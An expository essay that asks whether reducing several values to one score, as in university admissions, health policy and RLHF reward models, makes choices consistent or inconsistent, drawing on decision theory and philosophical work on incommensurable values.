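# Does putting several values into one number make choices inconsistent? People and reward models

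## Values, scores and four kinds of inconsistency

People often care about several things at once but have to pick one option. A hiring panel wants both skill and reliability, and a health ministry weighs lives saved against cost. One option is seldom best on every count. A common solution is to give each option a single number and choose the highest. Universities do this with applicants. AI developers do it on a much larger scale, commonly training chatbots with the help of a neural network that gives each possible reply one number.

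An old objection to combining several values into one number is that it makes choices inconsistent, even among people who hold the same values, because values such as caution and kindness are different things. The usual answer is that the single number is what keeps choices consistent. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "inconsistent" covers several different faults, and a scoring method can fix one while causing another.

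### Options, criteria and rankings

An *option* is anything that somebody can choose or score, such as a policy, a job candidate or a chatbot's reply. A *criterion* is one value that a decider uses to judge options. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one criterion counts relative to another when a decider combines them. A *scalar score* is a single number given to each option, and the option with the higher number wins.

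Scores produce rankings. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it puts one above the other or ties them. It is *transitive* if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. Economists commonly assume completeness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) points out that people often make everyday choices without it. Someone choosing one of five objects doesn't need to rank the other four if she knows which she likes best. A person may also be unable to complete a ranking, as in the entry's example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

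Giving each option a single fixed score always produces a complete and transitive ranking, even if nobody's values do. This is because, for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and "larger than" is transitive.

### Three replies about stopping a medicine

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that the side effects of a prescription medicine are wearing them down and they want to stop taking it. Reply A gives a week-by-week plan for cutting the dose, with a fairly friendly tone and almost no warnings. Reply B is rather brusque, but it explains which symptoms need urgent attention and insists on a doctor's review before any change. Reply C is very sympathetic but offers little beyond a suggestion to call the pharmacist. A reviewer scores each reply out of 10 on three criteria.

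| Reply | Helpfulness | Caution | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The reviewer could compare the replies in pairs and prefer the one that does better on most of the criteria. A beats B on helpfulness and kindness, B beats C on helpfulness and caution, and C beats A on caution and kindness. Whichever reply the reviewer picks, another beats it on two of the three criteria.

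The philosopher Muñoz (2022) works through cases with this structure in *Sources of transitivity*. The cases adapt Condorcet's voting paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, even though each voter ranks the options consistently. Muñoz replaces the voters with criteria. Each reply keeps the same three numbers in every comparison, so the inconsistency comes from the rule for combining them.

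Muñoz does not recommend majority rule, and the table shows why. The rule counts the criteria on which an option leads and ignores the size of each lead. A leads B by 3 points on helpfulness and 3 on kindness, but B leads by 7 on caution, more than A's two leads combined. Anyone who thinks the size of a lead matters will want to add the scores instead.

But a more sensible-looking rule with only two criteria can also produce a circle. Muñoz discusses a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who was buying a house and could choose no fireplace, a basic one, or a better one. The basic fireplace seemed worth its $800, and the better one seemed worth the extra $300. Yet $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace, so having none seemed preferable to having the better one. On Muñoz's reading, the choice can depend on comfort as long as the difference in cost is small, but it depends on cost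 when the difference is large.

Adding the scores removes the circle, but the sum depends on the weights, and the table does not give any. The totals below come from adding the same judgements about the same replies in four ways.

| Way of adding | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (plain sum) | 16 | 17 | 16 | B |
| Helpfulness 0.5, caution 0.25, kindness 0.25 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 4.5 | A |
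| Helpfulness 0.25, caution 0.25, kindness 0.5 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 6.25 | C |
| Plain sum, with kindness out of 100 | 61 | 35 | 97 | C |

Any of the three replies can win. The last row needs more explanation because nobody intended to change a weight there.

### What the numbers can mean

How much you can learn from a score out of 10 depends on the type of scale it uses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). It sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

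On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number marks a harder stone but the steps need not be equal. Changing the numbers while keeping their order loses no information on such a scale, but it can change which option has the highest sum. If the helpfulness scores are only ordinal, the reviewer could have written 10, 5 and 2 instead of 9, 6 and 2, since A is still the most helpful reply and C the least. The plain sums then become 17 for A and 16 for each of the others, so the choice moves from B to A even though the reviewer still ranks the replies' helpfulness in the same order.

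On an *interval* scale, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful as well as the order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. A rise of ten degrees is the same anywhere on the scale, but the zero is a convention, so "twice as hot" is meaningless. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero, and only its unit can be changed, for example from inches to feet. Stevens thought that most scales widely used by psychologists were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, their values should not be averaged. But he did not want to ban averaging, because in many cases it had led to "fruitful results". The scores reviewers give on a form probably also fall somewhere between ordinal and interval scales.

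Even with three good interval scales, the reviewer needs a *common unit* to add the scores, which means some reason to treat a point of kindness as worth the same as a point of caution, or twice as much, or half. The scales don't need a common zero. If the form started kindness at 20 instead of 0, every total would rise by 20 and the choice would stay the same. But changing the unit can change the choice. If the form records kindness out of 100, C's 9 becomes 90 and B's 2 becomes 20, and the plain sum moves B from first place to last. Multiplying the kindness scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight on kindness by ten.

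The reviewer can get the old totals back by dividing the weight on kindness by ten. This restores the old rate of exchange between kindness and caution, but nothing in the table shows whether that rate was right. Even when two scales both run to 10, a point on one may not be worth the same as a point on the other.

Economists and psychologists often express every value in "utility", a general measure of how much an option is worth to somebody. Walasek and Brown (2023), writing about psychological models of everyday choice, argue that calling different values "utility" does not give them the common measure they lack.

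People can sometimes compare options that lack a common unit. A person can be right that one reply is better than another and have no idea by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes this from a more radical possibility, in which neither option is better and they are not equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz and others call such options *incommensurable*, while *Incommensurable Values* calls them incomparable and keeps "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit. Philosophers disagree about whether any options are incommensurable in Raz's sense.

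### Cycle, reversal, divergence, misrepresentation

Majority rule over the three criteria produced a *cycle*, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A decider with these preferences has no best option. Giving each option one fixed numerical score and choosing the higher score cannot produce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

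A *reversal* occurs when the order of two options flips with the wording of the question, the scale, or the other options present. The hundred-point form reversed B and C. Removing a losing option can also cause a reversal. Suppose the reviewer tries to make the criteria comparable by rescaling each one so that the best reply present gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then adds the scores. With all three replies present, B wins with 1.57, against 1.43 each for A and C. Without C, the reviewer has to rescale the criteria using only A and B, and A beats B by 2 to 1.

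*Divergence* is inconsistency between deciders. Two reviewers may agree on the criteria and on all nine numbers in the table but weight the criteria differently. One gives half the weight to helpfulness and chooses A, while the other gives half to kindness and chooses C. Each reviewer's own choices are orderly, but the outcome for an applicant, patient or customer still depends on which reviewer handles the case.

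The remaining fault is *misrepresentation*, where the score ranks options in a way the underlying values do not support. It can be hard to notice because the ranking may look flawless. The totals of 97, 61 and 35 give a complete and transitive ranking, and anybody who fills in the form the same way will get the same totals. But if the reviewer meant the three criteria to count equally, on the original scale, the ranking is wrong by the reviewer's own standard. A milder case is B's one-point lead over A in the plain sum. If the scores record only order, that lead depends on which numerals the reviewer happened to write down, and the reviewer's opinion of the replies does not support a ranking based on it.

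Each of these faults can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another or make it worse. Majority rule produces a cycle, but switching to the hundred-point form doesn't change its results, because multiplying every kindness score by ten still leaves C kinder than A and A kinder than B. Adding the scores never produces a cycle, but switching forms can change the ranking. A company could end divergence among its reviewers by imposing one set of weights on all of them, but if the weights were foolish, every reviewer would misrepresent the company's values in the same way.

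Divergence also raises the question of whether the two reviewers share the same values. They do if values are only a list of criteria, since both care about helpfulness, caution and kindness and nothing else. They also agree on how far each reply has these qualities, so the need to settle on weights seems to be what makes their choices differ. On another understanding, valuing something partly means valuing it *more or less than* other things, so a person who would give up a great deal of kindness for a little helpfulness has different values from one who would refuse. In that case, the reviewers disagree about values, and the scores only make the disagreement visible.

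In a middle case, people may have rough priorities, such as that caution matters a good deal when medicines are involved, but no number as exact as 0.25 until they have to fill in a form. Two such people could have the same priorities beforehand and still write down different numbers. Much of the argument over scoring depends on which of these descriptions fits how people really decide, and writers on both sides do not always say which one they mean.

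### Reward models

In AI, scalar scores usually come from a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to give each reply one number. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty in this last step keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point as it is adjusted for higher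 scores. Developers can also use a reward model more directly, by generating several replies to a question and keeping the one with the highest score.

The people who make the comparisons are called *labellers*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking them to compare texts instead of marking each out of 10: a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph, but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. In Stevens's terms, the labellers supply order, and a formula later produces the scores.

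That formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It starts from the assumption that each option has some hidden strength, a positive number *p*, and that the chance of a judge preferring option *i* to option *j* is *i*'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An option three times as strong as its rival therefore wins 75% of the time. Strengths have to be positive, which is inconvenient for a neural network, so developers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score *r* can be any number at all. The formula then becomes

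$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

and the only thing that matters is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being the labeller's choice, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the reward model scores both replies, and the formula converts the difference into the probability that the labeller would choose as she did. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores the reply she chose 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scores that reply 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network in small steps to make the average loss over all the comparisons as small as it can.

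A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, the developers added a layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model of 70 billion parameters. This layer converts the model's internal state at the end of a reply into one number. They also built a newer kind, the *generative* reward model, which writes a critique of the reply and then a score based on that critique. Single-number models of the Bradley–Terry type are still the standard in RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes judging replies criterion by criterion instead.

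The gap between two scores for the same question has a definite meaning, because the formula ties it to a probability, but a score of zero has none. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a different constant to the scores for each question leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So if a reply about medicines scores 4 and a reply about gardening scores 2, this does not show that the first reply is better, or even that it is good.

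The formula has no terms for helpfulness, caution or kindness. The reward model can learn how labellers weighed these values against each other only from their choices, and one choice reveals little. In Zhao's example, a labeller prefers the more cautious of two answers to a medical question over the shorter one, which does not settle how much she valued caution or brevity. With the three replies, a labeller who adds up weighted scores and prefers B to A must give caution a weight above 0.3. Nobody can infer more than that, because the remaining weight could go entirely to helpfulness or entirely to kindness. *The Specification Trap (2025)* raises a harder objection, that training one reward on many people's choices assumes a common scale for values that may not have one.

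More comparisons narrow the possible weights if the labellers all use the same ones, but they may not. Suppose a third of the labellers judge the three replies by helpfulness alone, a third by caution and a third by kindness. Two-thirds will prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that no set of scalar scores can reproduce this pattern.

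## The view that a single number makes choices consistent

A decider who always picks the option with the highest fixed score cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because "larger than" is transitive. If each score depends only on the option and not on what else is available, adding C also cannot change which of A and B scores higher. When A scores higher than B, the decider may therefore switch from A to C, but never from A to B. Two deciders who use the same fixed scores also choose alike, except perhaps when options tie.

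### From a ranking to a score

Economists make the stronger claim that anyone who chooses consistently chooses as if by a score. The Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give the conditions for a finite set of options. Someone who picks an option from a set must also pick it from any subset that contains it. If two options tie for best in a set, she must accept both or neither when more options are added. If her choices from every possible set meet these conditions, they match some complete and transitive ranking.

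We can turn that ranking into a score by giving each option one point for every option that it ranks at least as high as, including itself. If A ranks above B, then by transitivity A gets every point that B gets. A also gets a point for ranking at least as high as A, which B does not, so A scores higher. Tied options get equal scores.

Points of this kind record only order. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got more information from preferences by asking about gambles as well as certain outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The ranking of gambles must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy *independence*, which means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana must prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for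 a banana or chocolate. The last condition, *continuity*, means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

Continuity provides a way to measure preferences. Suppose a patient with a bad knee would most like a full recovery and would least like to lose the use of the leg, with the knee as it is now somewhere in between. Full recovery gets a 1 and losing the leg's use gets a 0. Now suppose an operation would lead to one of those two outcomes. If the patient is indifferent between having it and leaving the knee alone when the chance of full recovery is 80%, the present knee gets 0.8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four conditions exactly when outcomes can be given numbers like these, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted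 average utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities reflect how much risk the person would accept.

### Adding people and adding criteria

The economist John Harsanyi applied this result to groups in 1955. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, sets out the assumptions. Each individual's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do those of a planner who chooses for everyone. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too. It follows that the planner's utility *U* is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

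$$U = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n + b$$

If the planner also prefers any prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

An example helps explain why the rule has to be a sum. Policy X gives one person a utility of 10 and another 0, policy Y does the opposite, and policy Z gives each of them 5. A planner who likes equal outcomes might multiply the two utilities, which gives X and Y a score of 0 and Z a score of 25. Now suppose a coin toss decides between X and Y. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 5, the same as from Z, so both are indifferent and the planner has to be indifferent as well. But the planner's expected utility is 0 from the toss and 25 from Z. Only weighted sums pass every test of this sort, so a planner who favours Z for its equality must give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

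This argument also works with criteria in place of people. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when a decider may add scores on separate criteria. For gambles, the decider must care only about the odds on each criterion separately. Suppose one chatbot is equally likely to give a reply that is both helpful and cautious or one that is neither. Another is equally likely to give a helpful but reckless reply or a cautious but useless one. Each chatbot is helpful half the time and cautious half the time, so anyone who adds the two criteria must be indifferent between them. Many people would prefer one to the other. For example, advice about medicines that is helpful in tone but reckless in content may be worse than no advice, which would favour the first chatbot.

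For choices without risk and with at least three criteria, the main condition for adding up criteria is weaker. The rate at which a person would trade any two criteria must not depend on the levels of the others. When criteria interact, a person can still have a single utility for each option, but its formula will be more complicated than a weighted sum. Some objections to adding up criteria are therefore not objections to using a single score.

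### The money pump

A person could accept all of these theorems and still see no reason to satisfy their conditions. The money-pump argument is meant to give them a reason. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with the standard case, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. She should be willing to swap A for C, and then C for B. A trader then offers her A back for a small fee, and she pays because she prefers A to B. She now has A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

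Real people would probably notice that they were losing money. They could refuse the next trade, or decide at the start not to enter a series that ends in a loss. Defenders of the argument answer that the loss only illustrates a fault already present in the preferences, since a person who has them will always prefer some other option to the one she holds. That reply is persuasive for strict cycles, but a person who cannot rank two options has not made the same mistake.

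Gustafsson tries to extend the argument to her too. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he defends money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and makes a weaker case for continuity. Completeness is the most disputed of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements people hold but doesn't require them to have one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without contradiction. But the person can still lose money while those gaps remain.

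### Value leakage

The philosopher Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, describes how this can happen to two decision-makers with the same values. Suppose x+ is slightly better than x, and y is incommensurable with both. One decision-maker chooses between x and y, and the other between x+ and y. Their values allow the first to take x and the second to take y. Together they then get x and y, when they could have had x+ and y. Herlitz calls this "value leakage". If x+ is the same as x but $10 cheaper, a thousand repetitions waste $10,000.

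The letters can stand for three medical technologies, with figures from Herlitz. Each technology lengthens a patient's life and also improves its quality for eight years. The last column gives the sum of the two benefits in *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs), a common score in health policy that counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less.

| Technology | Years of life added | Quality gain, in years of full health | QALYs |
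|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Q− | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Suppose two health boards treat one patient each, and all the treatments cost the same. The first board can buy Q− or P, and the second can buy Q or P. Q is plainly better than Q−, but without a way to compare length of life with quality, neither board can rank P against its alternative. If the first board buys Q− and the second buys P, their patients gain a total of 17 years of life and 5.6 of quality. If the first had bought P and the second Q, the patients would have gained 18 years of life, a year more, with the same total quality.

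A shared score would have prevented the loss. If both boards had used the QALY totals, the first would have bought P and the second Q. Other scores might lead to different purchases, but no shared score that ranks Q above Q− could lead the first board to buy Q− and the second to buy P. If *s* is the shared score, those purchases require *s*(Q−) ≥ *s*(P) and *s*(P) ≥ *s*(Q). Together these give *s*(Q−) ≥ *s*(Q), which contradicts the ranking of Q above Q− that everybody accepted.

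The boards have to use the same score, though. If the first board gives quality double weight, it prefers Q− to P by 15 to 13.2. If the second gives it half weight, it prefers P to Q by 10.8 to 10. Each board has a complete and transitive ranking, but they still waste the same year of life.

Herlitz calls leakage a coordination problem, and boards that knew about each other's choices could avoid it by talking. Scoring removes the need to talk, which matters when hundreds of officials make decisions months apart. It also leaves less room for bias. When several options are acceptable, something other than the official criteria will settle the choice, and Herlitz warns that it may be prejudice. He is still not persuaded that scoring is the answer, because he thinks the choice among possible scores would be arbitrary.

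A post on the forum LessWrong, *A fungibility theorem*, gives a general version of the argument against leaving values unweighted. In its scenario, someone chooses a policy for all her future decisions and can also pick between policies at random. If her policy doesn't maximize any weighted sum of her values, then some other policy does at least as well by all of them and better by at least one. This holds even if she has no complete ranking beforehand, as long as she can put a number on how well each policy serves each value.

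### What governments pay for a year of life

If leakage is common in public policy, life-saving agencies should be paying very different amounts for each year of life they save. Two such agencies could save more years in total by moving money to the one that pays less. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), the risk researcher Tammy Tengs and her colleagues took cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States from published economic analyses and adjusted them, where they could, to make them comparable. The median cost was $42,000 for each year of life saved, but some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life.

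| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine. One toxin control, on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, according to the think tank NCPA. In a follow-up, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham looked at 185 measures with national data and estimated that redirecting the same spending to where it did the most good could save 60,200 more lives a year.

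The law professor Heinzerling (2002) argues in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that these numbers prove much less than they seem to. She was not neutral, since she had opposed Graham's nomination to run the White House office that reviews regulations, but her objections are specific. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 list were toxin controls, and regulators never put any of the nine into force. They had not even proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Regulators often rejected such measures because they cost too much, which is what a consistent decision-maker would do.

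The follow-up has a related problem. The Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures into force, yet Tengs said the study had assumed at least some implementation of all but 20 of its 185 measures. Some of the money the study moved to better uses was therefore probably not being spent in the first place. Tengs answered that experts had reported some use of these controls without regulation, but Heinzerling doubts that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

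Some of the spread also comes from differences between analysts' estimates, which are weak evidence of what governments value. The 1995 list includes two estimates for a ban on one type of foam insulation, $11,000 and $220,000 per year of life, and two for arsenic controls at glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million. The phosphorus-plant control appears five times in the follow-up.

The remaining objection is that saving years of life isn't the only purpose of these measures. Toxin controls also prevent non-fatal illnesses and protect ecosystems. Cost per year of life omits these benefits, as Tengs and her colleagues acknowledged. The score also contains value judgements. Counting years instead of lives favours the young. The researchers also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. Both choices make toxin control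 look worse, because the cancers it prevents tend to come late in life and long after exposure.

So the spread by itself is not good evidence of inconsistency. A convincing test would compare measures that governments had adopted, with costs estimated in the same way and similar benefits besides survival. If large gaps remained, they would be leakage. The published medians do make it fairly clear that American policy as a whole was not maximizing years of life per dollar. We can't tell from the prices whether it should have been, because that is a question about values.

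### One reward for every goal

The same view has an ambitious form in *reinforcement learning*, where an AI system, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that pursuing a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognize dirty dishes and remember where things go, and it might learn to persuade children to make less mess. They argued that one reward can also cover several aims, because it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises.

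*Reward is enough* is mainly about where abilities come from. Richard Sutton, one of its authors, had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which relates more directly to consistency. It holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward received over time. Bowling and colleagues asked exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories (sequences of what the agent observes and does) and of gambles between those histories. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, some reward always expresses it, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

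Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler reward that depends only on the latest step. For this the ranking has to meet a fifth condition, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. It amounts to saying that the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* must have the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and *γ*(*t*), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the rest counts. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it can't turn the worse one into the better one. Many ordinary goals break this rule. A tourist may want to spend the afternoon in a park if she spent the morning in a museum, and in a museum if she spent the morning in a park. She can still score whole days consistently. She just can't do it with a reward for each visit that ignores the visits before it. Shakerinava and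 Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, found that rewards which simply add up, without any discount, need a stricter condition still.

A chatbot's reward model usually scores a finished reply, so the fifth condition matters less there than completeness does. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two things from having no preference between them, and their theorem rules out the second. One of those colleagues, David Abel, later took up the point with Ho and Harutyunyan in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A designer who writes a reward function has ranked the two anyway, perhaps without meaning to. The three researchers would keep reward, but they think designers should know what they give up by using it.

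*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) goes further, arguing that no scalar reward can represent the goals of agents that adapt as living things do. Its reasons are that evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank as better or worse, and that these organisms aim to persist, not to maximize anything. This argument is less convincing, because a grasshopper could have complete preferences among its possible actions even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. An aim of doing well enough is also easy to score, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

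### Where the weights come from

All of these theorems start with preferences and derive numbers from them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to a word, because a reward of 7 means nothing until somebody connects it to a preference, and two sets of rewards with quite different numbers can mean the same thing. A score can therefore record a ranking that a decision-maker already has, but it can't determine what that ranking ought to be.

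This matters most for people whose preferences are inconsistent, since they most need the help. *A fungibility theorem* gives the example of a child who would rather be a dinosaur than an astronaut, an astronaut than a mermaid, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Any score ends the cycle by overruling at least one of these preferences, and the theorems give no reason to overrule one rather than another.

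Harsanyi's weights have a similar gap. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the original theorem takes one set of individual utilities as given, so the weights could be different for another set. Mongin answered this by proving a version in which the same weights apply whatever the individuals' utilities are. Even then, the weights are equal only if we also assume that the planner treats everybody alike. That is a natural assumption about people, but there's no similar reason to think that helpfulness and caution should count equally.

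The theorem about policies guarantees only that suitable weights exist. One commenter on the post pointed out that a decider who never wastes anything may still need different weights when the available options change, as two people bargaining over a shared purchase might. Another noted that the theorem rules out negative weights but doesn't otherwise show how to choose them.

The same is true of the reviewer who could make any of the three medicine replies win by changing the weights. Any fixed set of weights gives a complete and transitive ranking that no trader could exploit. A score that only counted the words in each reply would do the same.

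## The view that some values share no common scale

The theorems that support using a single score assume that a decision-maker can rank every pair of options. But many philosophers think some pairs have no ranking, and that neither more thought nor more information would supply one. Their main argument concerns what happens when one of two options is slightly improved.

### The small-improvement argument

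The philosopher Ruth Chang gives an everyday case in *Hard Choices* (2017). Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. To find out whether they taste equally good, she adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally good, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. But she may try both again and still find neither better. With *x* for the plain pie, *x+* for the pie with cream and *y* for the sorbet, the argument runs as follows.

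1. Neither *x* nor *y* is better than the other.
2. *x+* is slightly better than *x*.
3. *x+* is not better than *y*.
4. If *x* and *y* were equally good, anything better than *x* would also be better than *y*, so *x+* would be better than *y*. Step 3 rules this out.
5. So *x* is not better than *y*, not worse than *y*, and not equally good.

Raz used the same argument about careers. Someone who can't rank life as a lawyer against life as a clarinettist probably still can't if the legal career is made slightly better. Herlitz applies the argument to health policy. Suppose that neither curing a certain number of headaches nor saving one life is better than the other. If the two were equally good, curing the headaches and giving someone a dollar would be better than saving the life, which is hard to believe.

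A score cannot represent judgements like these. Suppose *x* gets a 10. Then *y* must also get a 10, because any other number would put it above or below *x*. The improved option *x+* must score more than *x*, say 10.1, so it also scores higher than *y*. Chang (2005) points out in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that a real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Treating the scores as ordinal does not help, because the problem is their order, not the size of the gaps between them.

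Ignoring small gaps doesn't work either. If an option counts as better only when it leads by a full point, *x+* no longer beats *y*, but it also no longer beats *x*.

A reward model has the same difficulty with probabilities. Suppose labellers split evenly between a brusque reply full of warnings and a kind reply with few, and 90% of them prefer a version of the kind reply with one clumsy sentence fixed over the original kind reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two original replies have equal scores, and the corrected reply scores about 2.2 points more than either. The model must then predict that 90% of labellers will choose the corrected reply over the brusque one. If a clumsy sentence has little to do with how people weigh kindness against caution, the real figure could be much closer to 50%.

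### Ignorance, incomparability, parity and vagueness

The argument shows at most that *x* is not better than, worse than or equal to *y*. Philosophers disagree about how the two compare, if at all, and some reject the argument's premises.

Donald Regan is among those who reject the view that some values share no common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that when two things are described fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. On his view, people who can't choose between two careers simply don't know which is better. If Regan is right, every option has a true position in the ranking, and a score is an estimate of it. The score may be badly wrong, but better information could improve it.

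Chang replies that ignorance can't explain the dessert case. The person choosing has tasted both desserts and is judging only which tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Regan's supporters could accept this about taste and still say that careers and medical treatments are different. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) therefore describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither shows more talent. She says the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for the alternatives. This case is less convincing than the dessert case because a careful committee could still miss a small difference.

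Raz thinks that some options can't be compared, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Any scores would then misrepresent the pair, even if they were tied. Raz also thinks that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them properly. For example, many people would be indignant if they were offered money to leave their spouse for a month. On his account, they think that companionship and money can't be compared, not necessarily that companionship is worth more. Somebody who disagreed would not be capable of that kind of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

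Chang herself thinks the options can be compared, and that two options may be *on a par* as well as better, worse or equally good. She argues for this with a chain of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A small change in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, so, working back up the chain, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. If neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap.

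If Chang is right, some options are on a par, and a score leaves out that relation. But she also thinks that people can commit themselves to one of two such options and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. An institution might adopt weights in a similar way, as a decision about what it stands for rather than as a measurement.

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022) that "better" is vague in the way that "redder" is. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and a bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours between red and purple there is no definite answer. People could make the word precise in many acceptable ways, which Broome calls sharpenings. One thing is definitely better than another only if it is better on every sharpening. Of the three views that don't appeal to ignorance, this one is the easiest to reconcile with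 scoring. A score can follow one acceptable sharpening without contradicting anything that is definitely true, although it makes borderline rankings look definite.

Broome used to rest much of his case on a "collapsing principle". Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which would require France to be definitely large, and that China is definitely better than France, which would require France to be definitely not large. Elson still thinks that incommensurability is vagueness, and he defends that view without the principle in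 *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

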